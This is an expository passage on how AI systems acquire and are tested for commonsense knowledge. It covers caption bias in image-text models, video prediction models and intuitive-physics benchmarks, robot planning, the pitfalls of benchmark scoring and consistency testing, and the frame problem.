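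Captions have their own reporting bias. People caption a photo "at the game today!" rather than describing the 37 people standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, for words about position, number, time and negation, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They also tested a range of models on multiple-choice questions about images. The CLIP model in the table learned from LAION by matching pictures to captions, whereas GPT-4o and o1 are general models from OpenAI that produce text.

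| What the caption has to get right | Share of LAION captions | CLIP ViT-H/14 | GPT-4o | o1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.7% | 60% | 91% | 88% | 11% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 59% | 95% | 97% | 50% |
| Position | 0.1% | 26% | 92% | 98% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 13% | 22% | 65% | 25% |

By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions. Kamath and colleagues trained or collected 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size and amount of training data, and the larger ones were hardly better at handling position, time or negation. Adding foreign captions translated into English didn't help either, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

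The title's claim that scale can't overcome the problem fits CLIP better than the other models. GPT-4o and o1 came close to the human score of 100% on position and time. Their developers haven't published what data they used, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or deliberately chosen examples made the difference. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may have closed more of the gap.

### Knowing what is not the case

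Negative knowledge is knowing that a statement is false, such as that milk belongs in the oven. Text supplies little of it, because there are vastly more false statements than true ones and nobody has a reason to write most of them down. A caption for a picture of a dog and a cat won't mention that there are no parrots. A system that learns from text alone can confuse false statements with true ones that are too obvious to mention, since both are missing. This is also why the training data for Vera, the plausibility model, had to include manufactured false statements.

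Kamath and colleagues tested a narrower skill, understanding the word "not". A model saw a picture of an object and had to choose the one true caption among four of the form "a photo of a cup that is not blue". The CLIP models scored between 11% and 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They recognised the object's attributes but ignored the "not", so they tended to choose captions that named what was visible. GPT-4o also scored below chance, although it was good at position. o1, which reasons at length before answering, reached 65%, the highest score of any model tested.

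These results are better evidence about language than about negative knowledge, and they come from models looking at images, so a model that works only with text might do better or worse. But the cause that Kamath and colleagues propose, the rarity of true negative descriptions, applies to text as well. They tested a remedy by asking people to caption 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions for COCO, a widely used set of captions, 2 of the 100 captions contained a real negation, compared with 52 when the instructions explicitly asked for negation. Asking for longer captions produced only more of what people already tended to mention.

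They tested the effect on training only for counting. Further training on 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, raised one model's score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. That is a modest gain from a small amount of data, and people had to supply the missing kind of knowledge on request, much as they did for Cyc and ATOMIC. Captions written by GPT-4 didn't solve the problem, because they had similar gaps and sometimes confused left with right.

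### Predicting the hidden part of a video

A video of a kitchen shows objects that stay where they are, fall when dropped and don't pass through tables. V-JEPA (JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture"), a family of models from Meta, learns from such footage by predicting its hidden parts. It differs from most earlier video predictors in what it predicts.

A simple video predictor would have to produce the missing pixels, including every reflection and ripple. V-JEPA instead predicts an abstract representation, a list of numbers that a network computes from that part of the video. According to Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, training goes as follows. A program hides a large block of the picture for the whole length of a clip. An encoder network turns the visible part into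 numbers, and a predictor network uses these to guess the numbers for the hidden part. A second encoder, which sees the full clip, computes the target. The training procedure reduces the difference:

```
loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − slow encoder(hidden part) |
```

The weights of the slow encoder are a running average of the first encoder's recent weights. Without a precaution like this, both encoders could reach zero loss by giving every clip the same numbers. Because the first encoder learns together with the predictor, it tends to keep predictable information, such as where a ball is heading, and drop unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of light on its surface.

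Such a model is hard to test because it can't answer questions. Garrido and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible to them. The model sees the first frames of a video and predicts the representation of the following ones. The error between this prediction and the representation of the actual frames counts as the model's "surprise". Test videos come in pairs that are identical except that one contains an impossible event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out on the other side in only one. The model is right if its error is larger for the impossible video.

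V-JEPA judged 98% of the pairs correctly on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored little better than untrained networks.

Training on tutorial videos such as cooking lessons worked best, and training only on short clips of hand movements gave results close to chance. A model trained on as little as 128 hours of unique footage, repeated many times, scored above 70% on every property tested. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence that a system doesn't need the inborn knowledge of objects that some psychologists believe infants have.

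The model succeeded mostly on tests of whether single objects keep existing, keep their shape and move continuously. It did no better than an untrained network on collisions, on solid objects passing through each other, or on changes of colour. The 98% is also a best-case figure, because the researchers chose the number of visible frames that gave the highest score for each property, though they did this for every model they compared.

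### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple scenes with realistic ones from a video-game engine. Its 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, test whether objects persist, keep their form, move continuously and stay solid. In every video, something is hidden for a while, sometimes because the camera turns away. The videos come in groups of four that cover two scenes, and an outcome that is possible in one scene is impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by always treating one kind of movement as suspicious. For example, a rolling ball should change course if there is a brick in its path and carry on if there isn't.

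| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representation | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representation | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed image | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56% | 56% |
| People | | | 96% |

Guessing scores 50%, so the models that had nearly solved the first version did barely better than chance on the second. These are also each model's best results from about a dozen settings. Limited memory is one likely reason for the drop. Current models of this type process three or four seconds of video at a time, and an object in IntPhys 2 can stay out of sight for a good part of that. More footage may not solve the problem. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, far more than its predecessor, but scored only about four points higher on the second version and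 eleven points lower on the first.

### What the prediction error measures

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) suggests that part of the problem lies in the surprise measure. It instead trained small classifiers on each model's internal activations to separate possible from impossible events. V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on IntPhys 2 with a simple linear classifier and 78% with one that could combine information over time. Shuffling the frames lowered the higher score by 24 points. The model's representation therefore contained usable information about the events, spread across the frames. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, did almost as well at 76%, so predicting abstract representations may matter less than the first results implied. All the scores differ by multiples of about two points, which suggests a small test set.

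*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) found much weaker information about physics with linear classifiers. V-JEPA 2 reached 58% on physics, but 98% on identifying which of four colour and brightness versions of a video it was seeing. The main experiment tested the surprise measure directly, using simulated clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so the impossible clips showed it stopping over the gap or falling through the platform.

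The error was higher on average for stopping than for falling, both over gaps and on platforms. If it tracked physics, it would have been higher for stopping in mid-air and for falling through the platform. Perhaps stopping is harder to predict than continued motion. When the researchers set a fixed level of error as the threshold for "impossible", the model was right 81% of the time over gaps but only 27% of the time on platforms, so a test with only gaps would have made it look competent. It also flagged 69% of the normal clips as impossible.

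Other changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. In tests of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model on a different set of videos, freezing a clip on one frame usually raised the error, while shifting the colours of the whole clip lowered it.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the error occurs in the right place. They marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible and compared the error there with the average over the whole video. In one pair, the error in the marked area was correctly higher for the impossible video, by 0.069, but the average error was 0.017 lower. In other pairs, the average gave the right answer only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. For one model, early in its training, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs.

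That model had learned from BabyView, about 870 hours of footage from cameras that infants and young children wore on their heads. Further training made the error in the marked areas larger, but accuracy improved only modestly. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that the missing ingredient may not be visual. The result counts against the idea that a child's point of view is enough, but it doesn't prove the paper's argument, since an infant gets far more than 870 hours of experience.

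Scores also depend on the test procedure. *Time-JEPA* (2026) applied one fixed procedure to all parts of GRASP and measured 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, which is about chance. Garrido and colleagues had reported 66% after choosing the best setting for each property. Training the model on more video raised the fixed-procedure score to 55.6%, and Time-JEPA, which also learns from recorded physical measurements, reached 57.8%. Together, these results support a weaker claim than the 98% result did. Video prediction teaches a network that objects tend to persist and move smoothly, but the network's prediction error doesn't yet dependably detect impossible events.

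### Adding actions

A model trained only on video can't learn what its own movements would cause. Garrido and colleagues suggest that this may be why collisions were so hard. Robot researchers have added the missing information by keeping a trained video encoder fixed and training a new predictor on recordings of a robot. This predictor uses the current representation and an action to predict the next representation.

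To pick up a cup, the robot receives a picture of the goal, such as its gripper around the cup. The program draws many random sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted representation is closest to that of the goal picture. It draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats this a few times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then observes the scene again and replans, so small errors don't accumulate. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which follows the earlier V-JEPA 2-AC.

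V-JEPA 2-AC needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings on top of the internet video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports its success on robot arms in two laboratories, with no training for the particular tasks:

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and put it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The system always succeeded at moving the arm to a position with nothing in the gripper. For picking up and placing, the researchers supplied three goal pictures in order, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and finally in place, so the system had to work out the movements but not the sequence of steps. It took about 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with about four minutes for a comparable method that generates pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), but 16 seconds is still too slow to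 catch a carton as it tips over.

Models that take actions into account have higher errors when something is wrong, but again not only then. *LeWorldModel* (2026) had higher errors when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. Hristov and colleagues confirmed that a wrong action raised the error in this model and two similar ones, and found that a change of colour did too.

### Text and video compared

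Video models have so far been much smaller than language models. The encoder of V-JEPA 2 has 1.2 billion parameters, while the language models that Kocijan and colleagues discuss have 100 billion and learned from half a trillion words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,800 years to read that much, while a million hours of video would take 114 years to watch. These times compare only exposure. An hour of video takes far more storage and processing than the 15,000 words a person could read in that time.

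Text covers a wider range of everyday knowledge than video, including what people want, what would embarrass them, what things cost and what happens over months. Video still contains some knowledge about people, because it shows what they do next. *Epic-Kitchens*, a set of recordings from cooks' head-mounted cameras, tests whether a model can anticipate the next action. V-JEPA 2's five best guesses included the right action about 40% of the time, according to *World Models*.

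Video is better than text at capturing the details of movement. A sentence can explain that a full carton is heavy and tips easily, but it doesn't contain the path that a gripper has to follow around it. The robot results show that a network can use unlabelled footage for this, with a few dozen hours of action recordings. Language models that also accept video haven't automatically combined the strengths of both. Those that Bordes and colleagues tested in 2025 had learned mainly from text and scored between 52% and 56% on IntPhys 2.

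For a household robot, present evidence favours combining a language model with a predictor trained on video and robot recordings. The language model is better for deciding that milk left out all weekend should go down the sink, and for listing the steps in order, which researchers had to supply to V-JEPA 2-AC as pictures. The predictor is better for lifting the carton without crushing it. Neither has been shown to reliably recognise when something impossible has happened, so a robot that found the carton in a different place on Monday would still need another way to work out that somebody had moved it.

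## Testing coverage and reliability

To decide whether to trust an AI system with household tasks, people need to measure both its coverage (how much everyday knowledge it holds) and its reliability (how consistently it applies that knowledge). Published scores usually combine the two, and lucky guesses, memorised test questions and mistakes in the answer key can also affect them.

### Planning a test

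A tester should first write down whom the system will serve and in what situations, because common sense as a whole is too broad to sample. A narrower subject, such as what adults in Dutch households expect from a helper in the kitchen, is manageable. The population determines whose answers count as right, and the situations determine which questions belong in the test.

She then needs a sample of those situations. Questions she invents will favour whatever comes to mind first, as volunteers' entries did in ConceptNet. Questions collected because a model once failed them will make systems look worse than they are in daily use. She could instead ask fifty households to keep notes for a week, then draw situations at random from the notes, including the dull ones. The sample must be large if mistakes have serious consequences. A system that makes no mistakes in 300 random situations could still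 fail about 1% of the time, and a robot that meets 30 such situations a day would then fail about twice a week.

To score the answers, she needs several people from the chosen population to say what they would do in each situation, preferably in their own words. If they disagree, there is no single right answer, so she should count those situations separately.

The system should then answer each question several times and in several wordings. For example, a hypothetical test of 200 situations, with three wordings each and three runs per wording, would produce nine answers per situation and 1,800 in all.

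| Outcome | Situations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right all nine times | 150 | 1,350 |
| Right five times out of nine | 30 | 150 |
| Never right | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 1,500 |

The system averaged 83% accuracy across 200 situations, each tested several times. It was right at least once in 90% of them but right every time in only 75%. It may lack the knowledge needed for the 20 situations it always got wrong. In the 30 with mixed results, it probably has the knowledge but uses it inconsistently, which calls for a different remedy. Some of these mixed results could be luck, especially if the system only had to choose between two options. The 75% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way because 200 situations is a small sample, and repeating the same questions would hardly reduce it.

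People from the same population should answer the same questions under the same conditions. A system's score of 75% is poor if ordinary adults score 97%, but less alarming if they score 80%.

### What a multiple-choice score hides

Few published tests follow this plan. Most are fixed sets of multiple-choice questions, which are easy to run and mark. HellaSwag, for example, offers four continuations of an everyday scene, one of which is plausible, and Physical IQA offers two ways of reaching a practical goal.

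Guessing alone inflates such scores. If a system knows a certain share of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

```
score = known + (1 − known) / number of options
```

If a system guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 80% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers on a test with two options per question, and 73% on a test with four. This is a simplification, since a system with partial knowledge can rule out some options, but it shows why scores on tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable.

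A test is contaminated when its questions were in the text a model learned from. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) lists contamination among the faults that researchers have repeatedly found in such tests, along with unreliable labels and scores that depend on the marking method. If a model would get 70% of a test right unaided but has already seen a fifth of the questions and recalls their answers, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. Outsiders usually can't check for contamination because most developers don't publish their training data. Keeping the questions private helps, but testing a closed model still sends them to the developer's servers.

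Disputed labels can lower a good system's score. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's labels. If a tenth of the labels in a two-option test are wrong, a system with perfect common sense scores 90%. A score of 95% can be a bad sign, since the system must be reproducing some of the errors, perhaps because it learned the annotators' habits or had seen the answer key.

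The wording or position of the options in a multiple-choice test can give the answer away. WinoGrande, the large successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge, was built with a filter to remove word associations that did so. TimeDial is a test about time in conversations. In the version that Gevers and Daelemans used, the correct answer always comes in the same place, so a program could get everything right by always choosing that place. They avoided the problem by scoring the text of each option separately, so that its position couldn't help.

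Open questions give the model no answer options to choose from. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) presents 15,000 "why" questions about real people, places and events. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. There are three accepted answers: she isn't a South Korean citizen, she was born long after he took office in 1979, and he didn't win the office in a public election. Models that did well on earlier common-sense tests, including OpenAI's o3, often failed on these questions. But the questions also require facts about little-known people, so a wrong answer may reflect a gap in encyclopedic knowledge rather than poor common sense. Answers are also harder to mark because an unlisted answer can be correct, and human annotators had to look for more valid causes before the set was complete enough to use.

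### Does repairing the benchmarks help?

Several groups have tried to fix the old tests by deleting or rewording bad questions. Gevers and Daelemans checked whether these repairs matter. They tested 23 models with publicly available weights on the original WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and on one repaired version of each. They took a model's answer to be the option to whose words it assigned the highest average probability.

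Repairing the benchmarks barely changed how the models ranked, even for HellaSwag, whose repaired version keeps only about 1,500 of the original 10,000 questions. But the models ranked noticeably differently on WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande. This suggests that some models' success on WinoGrande depended on its exact wording.

Bad questions may lower every model's score by a similar amount, which makes all the scores too low without changing the ranking. A stable ranking can therefore help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

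Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether common-sense benchmark scores predict performance on eight other tasks that also depend on unstated knowledge. They fitted a formula to five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth family's scores on these tasks, repeating this for each family. The formula initially used each model's size and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They then checked whether adding the common-sense scores improved the predictions.

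| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Did common-sense scores help to predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a person who is missing information believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Somewhat |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies without stating it | 121 | On one of two measures |
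| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two measures |
| TimeDial | Which time or duration fits a conversation | 60 | On accuracy only |
| CEI | What a speaker feels or intends | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | No |

On False Beliefs, the formula explained 48% of the variation between models when it included the common-sense scores, but without them it did worse than predicting the average for every model. On TRIP, including the scores raised the variation explained from 4% to 45%. On Implicature, models that scored higher on some of the benchmarks tended to do worse.

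Buyers often pick the model that tops a leaderboard. In this comparison, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common, and a model's rank shifted by an average of six places between the two. The benchmarks' labels were no better a guide. Social IQA, which is meant to measure social understanding, didn't reliably predict performance on the social tasks better than the other benchmarks did.

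General ability may explain much of the remaining link between benchmark and task scores. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on the other tests, no single correlation between a benchmark and a task was statistically significant. But with only 23 models, the study could easily have missed a real link. It also provides little evidence about CEI, because the margin of error on 31 questions is up to 18 points either way. All six model families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) are several generations old. Benchmarks of this kind are useful for rejecting weak models, but choosing among strong ones requires testing them on the buyer's own situations.

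### Agreeing with people and predicting them

Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 language models without an answer key. Their 2,046 raters had judged whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most others would. Each model answered the same two questions in separate conversations, so that its first answer couldn't influence its second.

A model's *consensus* is the share of statements on which its own opinion matches that of the human majority. Its *awareness* is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The researchers combine them in a score called commonsensicality, which is their geometric mean. For Mixtral-8x22B, the best of the 35, consensus was 80.7% and awareness 84.0%:

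```
commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)
                  = √(0.807 × 0.840)
                  = 0.823, or 82.3%
```

The geometric mean penalises imbalance. Someone who always shared the majority's opinion but predicted it only half the time would score 71%, while an ordinary average would give 75%.

The median person scored 79.4%. When the researchers compared each model with every participant on the statements that participant had rated, 25 of the 35 models scored lower than the median person. Mixtral-8x22B beat 64.5% of the participants, and Claude 3 Opus beat about a third. All the models date from October 2022 to June 2024 except GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

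Newer and larger models didn't always score higher. GPT-5 scored 75.7%, while Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, scored 80.4%. The choice of statements probably explains this better than a gap in GPT-5's knowledge of everyday life. Nearly 40% of the statements come from aphorisms, political campaign emails and news articles. They include "We should sign up for the mailing list" and a claim that a particular politician will be an effective leader. A model that declines to endorse a candidate loses points if most raters agreed with the claim, though declining hardly shows a lack of common sense. GPT-5's own opinion matched the majority's on 71.9% of statements, but it correctly predicted the majority's opinion on 79.6%, which fits this explanation. Almost all the models did better when the researchers counted only factual statements or those about the physical world.

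The human data are noisy. Each participant rated only 50 statements, so chance alone could move a person's score by five or six points, which is more than the gap between the best model and the median person. Some of the majorities are also unreliable. If 55% of the population agrees with a statement, a random group of 23 raters will produce a majority against it about three times in ten.

The same data can also score statements instead of people, which is useful for building a test. A statement's consensus is twice the distance between the share of people who agree and 50%, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. "Experience is imperative to run a country" had 22 raters, of whom 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree:

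```
consensus         = 2 × (19/22 − 0.5) = 0.73
awareness         = 21/22             = 0.95
commonsensicality = √(0.73 × 0.95)    = 0.83
```

Twelve of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", giving it a consensus of only 0.14. A tester could drop such statements before marking anyone's answers, or keep them to see whether a system recognises that people disagree. But these scores need many raters per statement to be reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants randomly into two halves and scored each statement twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60.

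### SimpleBench and its nine people

Comparisons between AI systems and people often rest on limited evidence. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, with some trick questions. An early SimpleBench page from 2024, *Simple Bench*, reported scores of 90% or more for people and below 50% for leading models. It described the questions as fully private, to prevent contamination.

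Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that *SimpleBench* has 213 questions with six options each, and that a model's score is its average over five runs. The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions.

Models have since caught up. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 41.7% when the baseline first appeared. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led SimpleBench with 76.4%. Doroshenko, in a newsletter, recorded 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026. The introduction to SimpleBench still lists Claude Fable as the best model and puts people ahead of every model tested. But the highest score on record is 86.6%, which Tabbit's *SimpleBench*, a software vendor's page, listed for Claude Fable 5.1 in a snapshot of 8 September 2026.

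Whether 86.6% is above the human level depends on how much the nine people's scores varied. If the standard deviation was 10 points, which is a guess, the average for people like them would lie between 76% and 91%. Both Claude scores fall inside that range, so the site's claim that people are two points ahead of Claude Fable is no better supported than a claim that Claude Fable 5.1 is three points ahead of people. The rise from 41.7% is much more informative, because it is far too large to be explained by the small human sample.

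The test conditions also differ from ordinary use because the standard prompt tells the model to reason step by step and to "always pick the most realistic answer", a warning few people would add to an everyday question. The average over five runs doesn't show how reliable a model is. A model could average 80% by getting the same 80% of questions right every time, or by getting each question right four times out of five.

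### Asking the same question again

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) separates these two cases. The test has 100 questions that an adult should be able to answer in seconds. They are divided into 20 groups of five, and each group is built around one kind of mistake. For example, if your internet connection is down, should you google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider? Tang put each question to eight Claude and GPT models several times and had another language model grade the replies. Accuracy is the share of all replies that were correct, and consistency is the share of questions that a model got right every time.

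| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 16.3 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 15.7 points |

The average gap was 10.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent, so the better choice depends on whether an occasional wrong answer matters.

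The interpretation of these figures depends on the number of runs. Tang reports ten runs per question, but also 300 replies per model, which for 100 questions means three runs. The percentages fit three, since 80.3% is 241 correct replies out of 300. Three runs are a lenient test of consistency, because a model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time, but ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Testers should therefore always report the number of runs.

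If each model took the test three times, the table also shows the minimum number of questions it got right in some runs but not others. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 223 correct replies, of which 174 came from the 58 questions it always got right. The other 49 came from questions it got right once or twice, so there must have been at least 25 of those. On at least a quarter of the test, the model could give the right answer but did not do so reliably. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the minimum is 10 questions.

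Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before replying, raised accuracy by only about three points. It helped most on questions about what people mean, and it made GPT-5.4 worse on everyday physics. These group differences are weak evidence because each group has only five questions, so a different result on one question can change a group's score by up to 20 points. *BrainBench* also has no formal human baseline, and newer models have replaced all eight that Tang tested.

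In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on repeated and reworded questions. They grouped 544 elementary questions into families of four close variants. The five best of their 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly in each of four runs, those five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 12 models they highlight scored 18.6%.

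Each family has four variants, and each variant is run four times, giving 16 answers. A model that made mistakes at random 3% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual figure was 85.8%, so the mistakes must cluster in particular families, and a tester who finds one should look for more among similar questions. The test provides limited evidence about common sense, because only 16 of its 544 questions cover common sense and everyday physics, and 73% of the wrong answers came from questions that depended on seeing an image correctly. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

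People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday questions, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if he is facing it and turns right. Later in the session, the researchers repeated the questions each person had got wrong. The second answers matched the first only moderately well, and the match varied with the type of question. Some human errors are therefore slips, and others are mistakes people make consistently. A fair comparison would ask both people and AI systems each question twice, since single answers measure accuracy but not reliability.

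### Other languages and other customs

Tang translated all 100 questions into Chinese and repeated the test. Average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.0%. The largest drop was 8.3 points, for GPT-5.4 with extended thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking improved by six points, to 83.3%, the highest score in either language. Since there are only 100 questions, chance could account for much of the variation between models. But the small average difference suggests that most of the failures aren't caused by peculiarities of English wording.

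This tests language more than culture. Most of the questions concern facts that are the same everywhere, such as whether someone can search the web without an internet connection. Tang adapted cultural references where necessary, which makes the translation fairer but removes some of the differences that a cultural test would measure. A model could do equally well in both languages and still know little about local customs, such as how people in Chengdu behave at a wedding.

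Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 20 of them, such as whether to leave a tip, have different answers in the United States and Japan. A system that always gives the American answer would score 100% in the United States and 80% in Japan. The average score of 90% would not show that all its mistakes affect one group. Testers should therefore report a separate score for each population and pay most attention to the lowest.

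Tests should also vary the language of a question separately from the culture it concerns. Tonga and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote better statements about Egyptian customs in English than in Arabic, so a test in English could overestimate the quality of the answers users in Cairo would get. Local people have to write some of the questions, because a translator can only carry over what the original author thought to ask. Nearly all the raters in Nguyen and colleagues' study were English speakers in the United States, so their ratings provide a standard only for that population. The method is easy to apply to other populations, since it needs only a new list of statements and new raters.

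### Correct answers or shared beliefs

The choice of scoring method reflects a disagreement about what common sense is. Most benchmarks are built on the assumption that everyday questions have correct answers and that anyone who answers differently is mistaken. Nguyen and colleagues hold that common sense consists of the beliefs that members of a community share and know they share. On their view, a high benchmark score shows only that a model answers like the people who wrote the answer key.

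The case for scoring models against correct answers rather than majority opinion is strongest for physical matters. Milk left in the heat all weekend is sour whatever people believe. If most raters believed that milk kept for a week on the counter, a model that agreed with them would get a high commonsensicality score, but users who relied on it could get ill. Scoring by majority vote also can't reveal a community's false beliefs, because it treats the majority's answer as correct.

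The case for shared beliefs is strongest where the community creates the facts. For example, whether guests should take off their shoes depends only on what people in that place expect. Speakers also rely on shared beliefs when they leave things unsaid, but an answer key written by one researcher doesn't record which beliefs people share.

The evidence on disagreement partly fits both views. People disagree about common sense more than they should if it were only a matter of correct answers. But they agree more about some kinds of statement than others. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, statements that raters classed as facts were on average 9.4 points more commonsensical than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. Almost two-thirds of the statements were opinions, so the collection emphasises the area where the community view is most plausible.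 People would probably agree more about a collection drawn from kitchens, which would contain more facts about food and heat.

A tester can therefore use different standards for different questions. She should check answers about what happens to objects against the world, by experiment if necessary. She should check answers about manners, feelings and expectations against those of the people the system will serve. She should ask about awareness in both cases, because a system has to deal with people's beliefs even when they are wrong. If most guests think that all milk from a cupboard is unsafe, a robot serving unopened long-life milk needs information that the milk is safe and that somebody will probably object.

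## Finding the relevant knowledge and allowing for exceptions

A robot with knowledge of how milk behaves still has to find that knowledge among everything else it has stored, and it has to drop a conclusion that does not fit the particular carton it is handling. Researchers who built logic-based programs encountered these difficulties decades ago and called them the frame problem and the qualification problem. Both problems also arise in language models, in a different form.

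### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. A program that plans in logic needs formulas for what each action changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses an example with two of them:

```
after Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c
after Move(x, p), the position of x is p
```

Suppose a red box is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect a blue box in the garden. If the program's formulas describe only what each action changes, it can derive that the box is in the garden but not that it is blue, because nothing rules out that moving a box changes its colour. The designer has to add "frame axioms", which state what an action leaves unchanged. Here, one states that moving a box preserves its colour, and another that painting it preserves its position.

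Most actions don't change most properties, so the number of frame axioms is nearly the number of actions times the number of properties. A kitchen robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 frame axioms, most of them like "opening the fridge doesn't change the colour of the kettle".

A much shorter alternative is a single default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Its list of exceptions is open-ended. For example, moving a box into a pot of paint changes the box's colour. Ordinary logic can't express a rule with open-ended exceptions, but several special formalisms now can, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

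The solutions work best in simple settings. Davis and Marcus list the conditions under which researchers understand reasoning about actions well: events happen one at a time, every change results from an event, each event has one definite outcome, there is a single actor, and the program knows everything relevant at the start. Maria's kitchen violates nearly all of these. The milk sours gradually without anyone acting, a flatmate may move the carton, and the robot doesn't know whether anyone has opened it. Researchers also know a good deal about relaxing the conditions, but a kitchen requires relaxing most of them at once.

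### From unchanged facts to relevant ones

Philosophers took up the problem in a broader form. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly accurate when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked which of its beliefs a robot should reconsider after a given action.

In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. Checking every stored belief after every movement would be far too slow for a robot with millions of them. Most logic-based programs therefore update only the facts that the action directly concerns and leave the rest alone, so a robot that works this way loses track of the spoon. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

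It is hard to make the robot reconsider only what is relevant, because relevance depends on its purpose. If it is making tea, it matters that somebody can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is free. A designer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but the program would then need more rules to recognise the context from its relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress. Fodor compared the problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

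Faster search doesn't solve the problem of finding relevant knowledge. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to know that bananas and mandolins matter. It helps more to recognize that people also overlook consequences, so a robot may too, but the designer still has to decide where the robot should stop looking.

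A language model learns how much weight to give each word of its input during pretraining, without hand-written rules of relevance. Philosophers disagree about whether the broad problem of determining relevance arises for neural networks. In practice, the problem returns whenever developers want to add knowledge to a model's input, because they have to choose which statements to add.

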